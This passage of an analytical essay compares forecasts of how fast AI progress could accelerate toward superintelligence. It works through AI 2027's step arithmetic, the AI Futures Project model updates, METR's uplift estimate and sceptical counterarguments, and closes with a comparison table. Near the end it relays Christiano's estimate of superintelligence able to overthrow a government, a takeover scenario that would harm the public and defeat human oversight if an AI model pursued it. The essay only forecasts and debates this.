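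Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and how many times faster AI would make software progress at each milestone. To estimate the length of each step, they divided the human time by the speed-up, which grows along the way.

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they guessed that people alone would need about 4 years. They put the speed-up at 5 at the beginning and 25 at the end. A constant speed-up of 5 would shorten the 4 years to 9.6 months, and a constant 25 would shorten them to 1.9 months. If the speed-up rises exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, the time is:

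human time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

In this case, that gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61 = 0.40 years, or just under 5 months. In the scenario, the step runs from March to August 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The later steps require much more progress, but much larger speed-ups shorten them too.

Changing either guess changes the answer a lot. If people needed 10 years instead of 4, the step would take a year. If a superhuman coder only doubled the speed of progress, the step would take nearly 9 months. The time people would need is the harder guess to check, because nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher. The estimates for later steps concern systems even further from anyone's experience.

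The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of them, suggests treating it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published.

On AI 2027's own scorecard, progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. The AI blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift, which drives the whole forecast, was only 17% of the prediction. AI 2027 replied that AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction when the scoring was done, had since overtaken it. This answers only part of the objection, since a company can sell more AI without doing research any faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly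 doubled is a better reply, if it is right.

### What the later model changed

The group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced its method in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old model did, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before then.

The new model simulates how research inputs turn into software progress, rather than dividing a guess at how long humans would take by a guess at how much AI would speed them up. It separates coding ability from "research taste", the group's term for judgement about which experiments to run and what they show. The model measures taste against the spread among human researchers. In the group's main settings, AI's taste improves by 3 standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace.

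A rough calculation shows how much depends on this rate. Suppose AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and that a superhuman AI researcher needs the taste of the best among 1,000 people, about 3.2 standard deviations higher. At twice the 2025 pace of progress, AI's taste would rise by 6 standard deviations a year and reach that level in a little over six months. If taste improved by only 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, reaching that level would take more than three years, even with the pace doubled.

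The group has also changed how it dates the first milestone, "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model first based the date on METR's time horizon, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists serious weaknesses in that approach. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards, which greatly affects the date.

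They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs work out like this:

1. Coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, which is 1 above no help.
2. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which is 19 above no help.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings.
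4. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

Staff surveys at Anthropic imply faster growth. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. A 3.5-month doubling would bring the date forward to November 2027. They argue that if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, this distorts the doubling time much less than the level of uplift, but a growing exaggeration would make progress look too fast.

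The August version also simulates training runs, which makes the very fastest outcomes less likely, in line with Ord's argument about generation time.

The three authors shared a model but still disagreed widely. Their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

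### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automated coder had been getting earlier all year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved again, to November 2027. METR's November report then changed the whole group's forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

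The update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, which the group now defines by another choice. A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They dated it in several ways:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
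| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | late 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is close to what most writers mean by superhuman AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

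Most of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If Anthropic's index overstates real progress, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps their work, several of the dates are too early.

The February date also depends on treating METR's estimate as certain, because the group got it by keeping only the simulations in which a 1.7-fold acceleration happened. The full model had treated that acceleration as very unlikely. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a figure if the acceleration was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from a probability of 4%, the report would raise it only to about 17%. But the 4% came from a model that its authors now think was wrong, so it may have been far too low. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, so it is risky to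 rely on the same model for the next step.

thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and thinks some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also asks why a report that broadly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying should change anyone's forecast so much.

### When judgement improves more slowly than coding

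*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model that shows why a forecast could be slower. It splits research taste into two abilities. *Transfer* is the ability to choose small experiments whose results will carry over to large models, and *validity* is the ability to choose measures that reflect what people want from the AI. AI can practise transfer because every large training run shows whether a prediction was right. Validity is harder to practise because finding out that a measure was misleading may require using the AI in the real world.

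He keeps the AI Futures rate of 3 standard deviations per year of progress for transfer but uses 0.5 for validity. With these rates, his model predicts that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If validity also improves at a rate of 3, the date moves 20 months earlier to June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July 2027.

The 0.5 is a judgement call, as is the 3. The idea behind it gets some support from the contrast between the Amazon agents, which had a score to trust, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment, which had only reviews. Neither experiment measured how fast agents' judgement of this kind improves from one model to the next, so neither shows whether 0.5 or 3 is more accurate.

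### Extending METR's doubling

In a November 2026 post, Cotra extends the trend more directly. She argues that if AI now lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, more capable AI should shorten that time further, and each gain would bring the next one sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A simpler calculation than hers shows what kind of compounding the result requires. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after a fixed amount of further progress. The table gives progress in years at the old pace.

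| Progress needed to double the pace | Progress in the next 12 months | Time to make 10 years of progress | Time to make 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no limit | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 20 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 2.3 years | 32 months | 43 months |
| Pace never doubles again | 2 years | 5 years | 50 years |

METR's central estimates suggest something like the second row. If AI added nothing a year earlier, it raised the pace from 1 to 1.7 while Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress, or one doubling per 2.5 years of progress. Lifland and colleagues also consider a case in which AI had raised the pace to only 1.2 by May 2026. The increase since then would have been steeper, at one doubling per 1.9 years of progress, and a century of progress would take about 16 months. For a century of progress to take a year or less, the pace would have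 to double at least once per 1.4 years of progress.

If progress compounds strongly, the forecast barely changes whether superintelligence is 10 or 100 years of ordinary progress away. This is useful because nobody knows the distance. But the result also calls for caution, because most of the 100 years of progress would have to happen in the last few weeks, when training runs and experiments would still take time. The doubling rate comes from the change between two rough estimates at one company, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration is wide enough to produce any row in the table.

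The conclusion depends on acceleration continuing to compound, which Cotra calls a reasonable default expectation. The argument alarmed people partly because of who made it. But Cotra also said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The case for slower progress

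Using other data, Naam reaches a very different conclusion in a September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

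In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion gives four reasons: AI could complete only short pieces of AI research, each gain in capability should speed up progress less than the last, faster progress would require exponentially more compute and money, and he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report, published two months later, is direct evidence against the last reason, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute the other three, which concern whether an acceleration would continue.

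The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but point out that each unit of progress has also become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. How much that slows progress depends on r, whose value is disputed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees because of what happened in mathematics. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 it had solved one of the field's most famous open problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has many easy discoveries that someone persistent enough could make by combining known methods. The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable scores. Mathematics is a poor guide to the parts that depend on what ronbodkin calls validity, because a proof is either right or wrong.

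### The forecasts compared

The most dramatic forecasts come from a small group of people who know each other's work well, and Mother Jones describes many of their premises as hotly contested. Several of them changed their minds because of the same redacted report, so their forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmations. One of them, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, as relayed by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

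Christiano's figure and the AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments did, the gap could be much longer even if these forecasters were right about the technology.

In the table, a start point of "now" means the forecaster counts from the date of the forecast, whether or not today's AI is human-level.

| Forecast | Date | Start point | End point | Gap | Assumption that drives it |
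|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–13 | Typical person's level in most professions | Far above every person in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Respondents' judgement |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could do 20% of jobs by value | Significantly superhuman AI | Up to about 4 years | Compute needed for full automation |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 9 months | Guessed human times and speed-ups |
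| Metaculus question by casens | October 2025 | Weak AGI | Best people's level at any task, physical ones included | Median 32.6 months | Forecasters' judgement |
| Metaculus oracle question | November 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent question-answerer | Median 21.2 months | Forecasters' judgement |
| Naam | September 2026 | Now | Sudden jump to superintelligence | Not expected soon | Self-improvement loop is 5–10 times too weak |
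| Cotra | November 2026 | Now | Superintelligence | Within a year, as a naive extrapolation | Acceleration keeps compounding |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Now | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance within 14 months | METR's estimate is right and research taste improves quickly |
| ronbodkin | November 2026 | Now | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 27 months | Judgement about hard-to-measure goals improves slowly |
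| Christiano, relayed by thezvi | November 2026 | Now | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 chance within a year | No deliberate slowdown |
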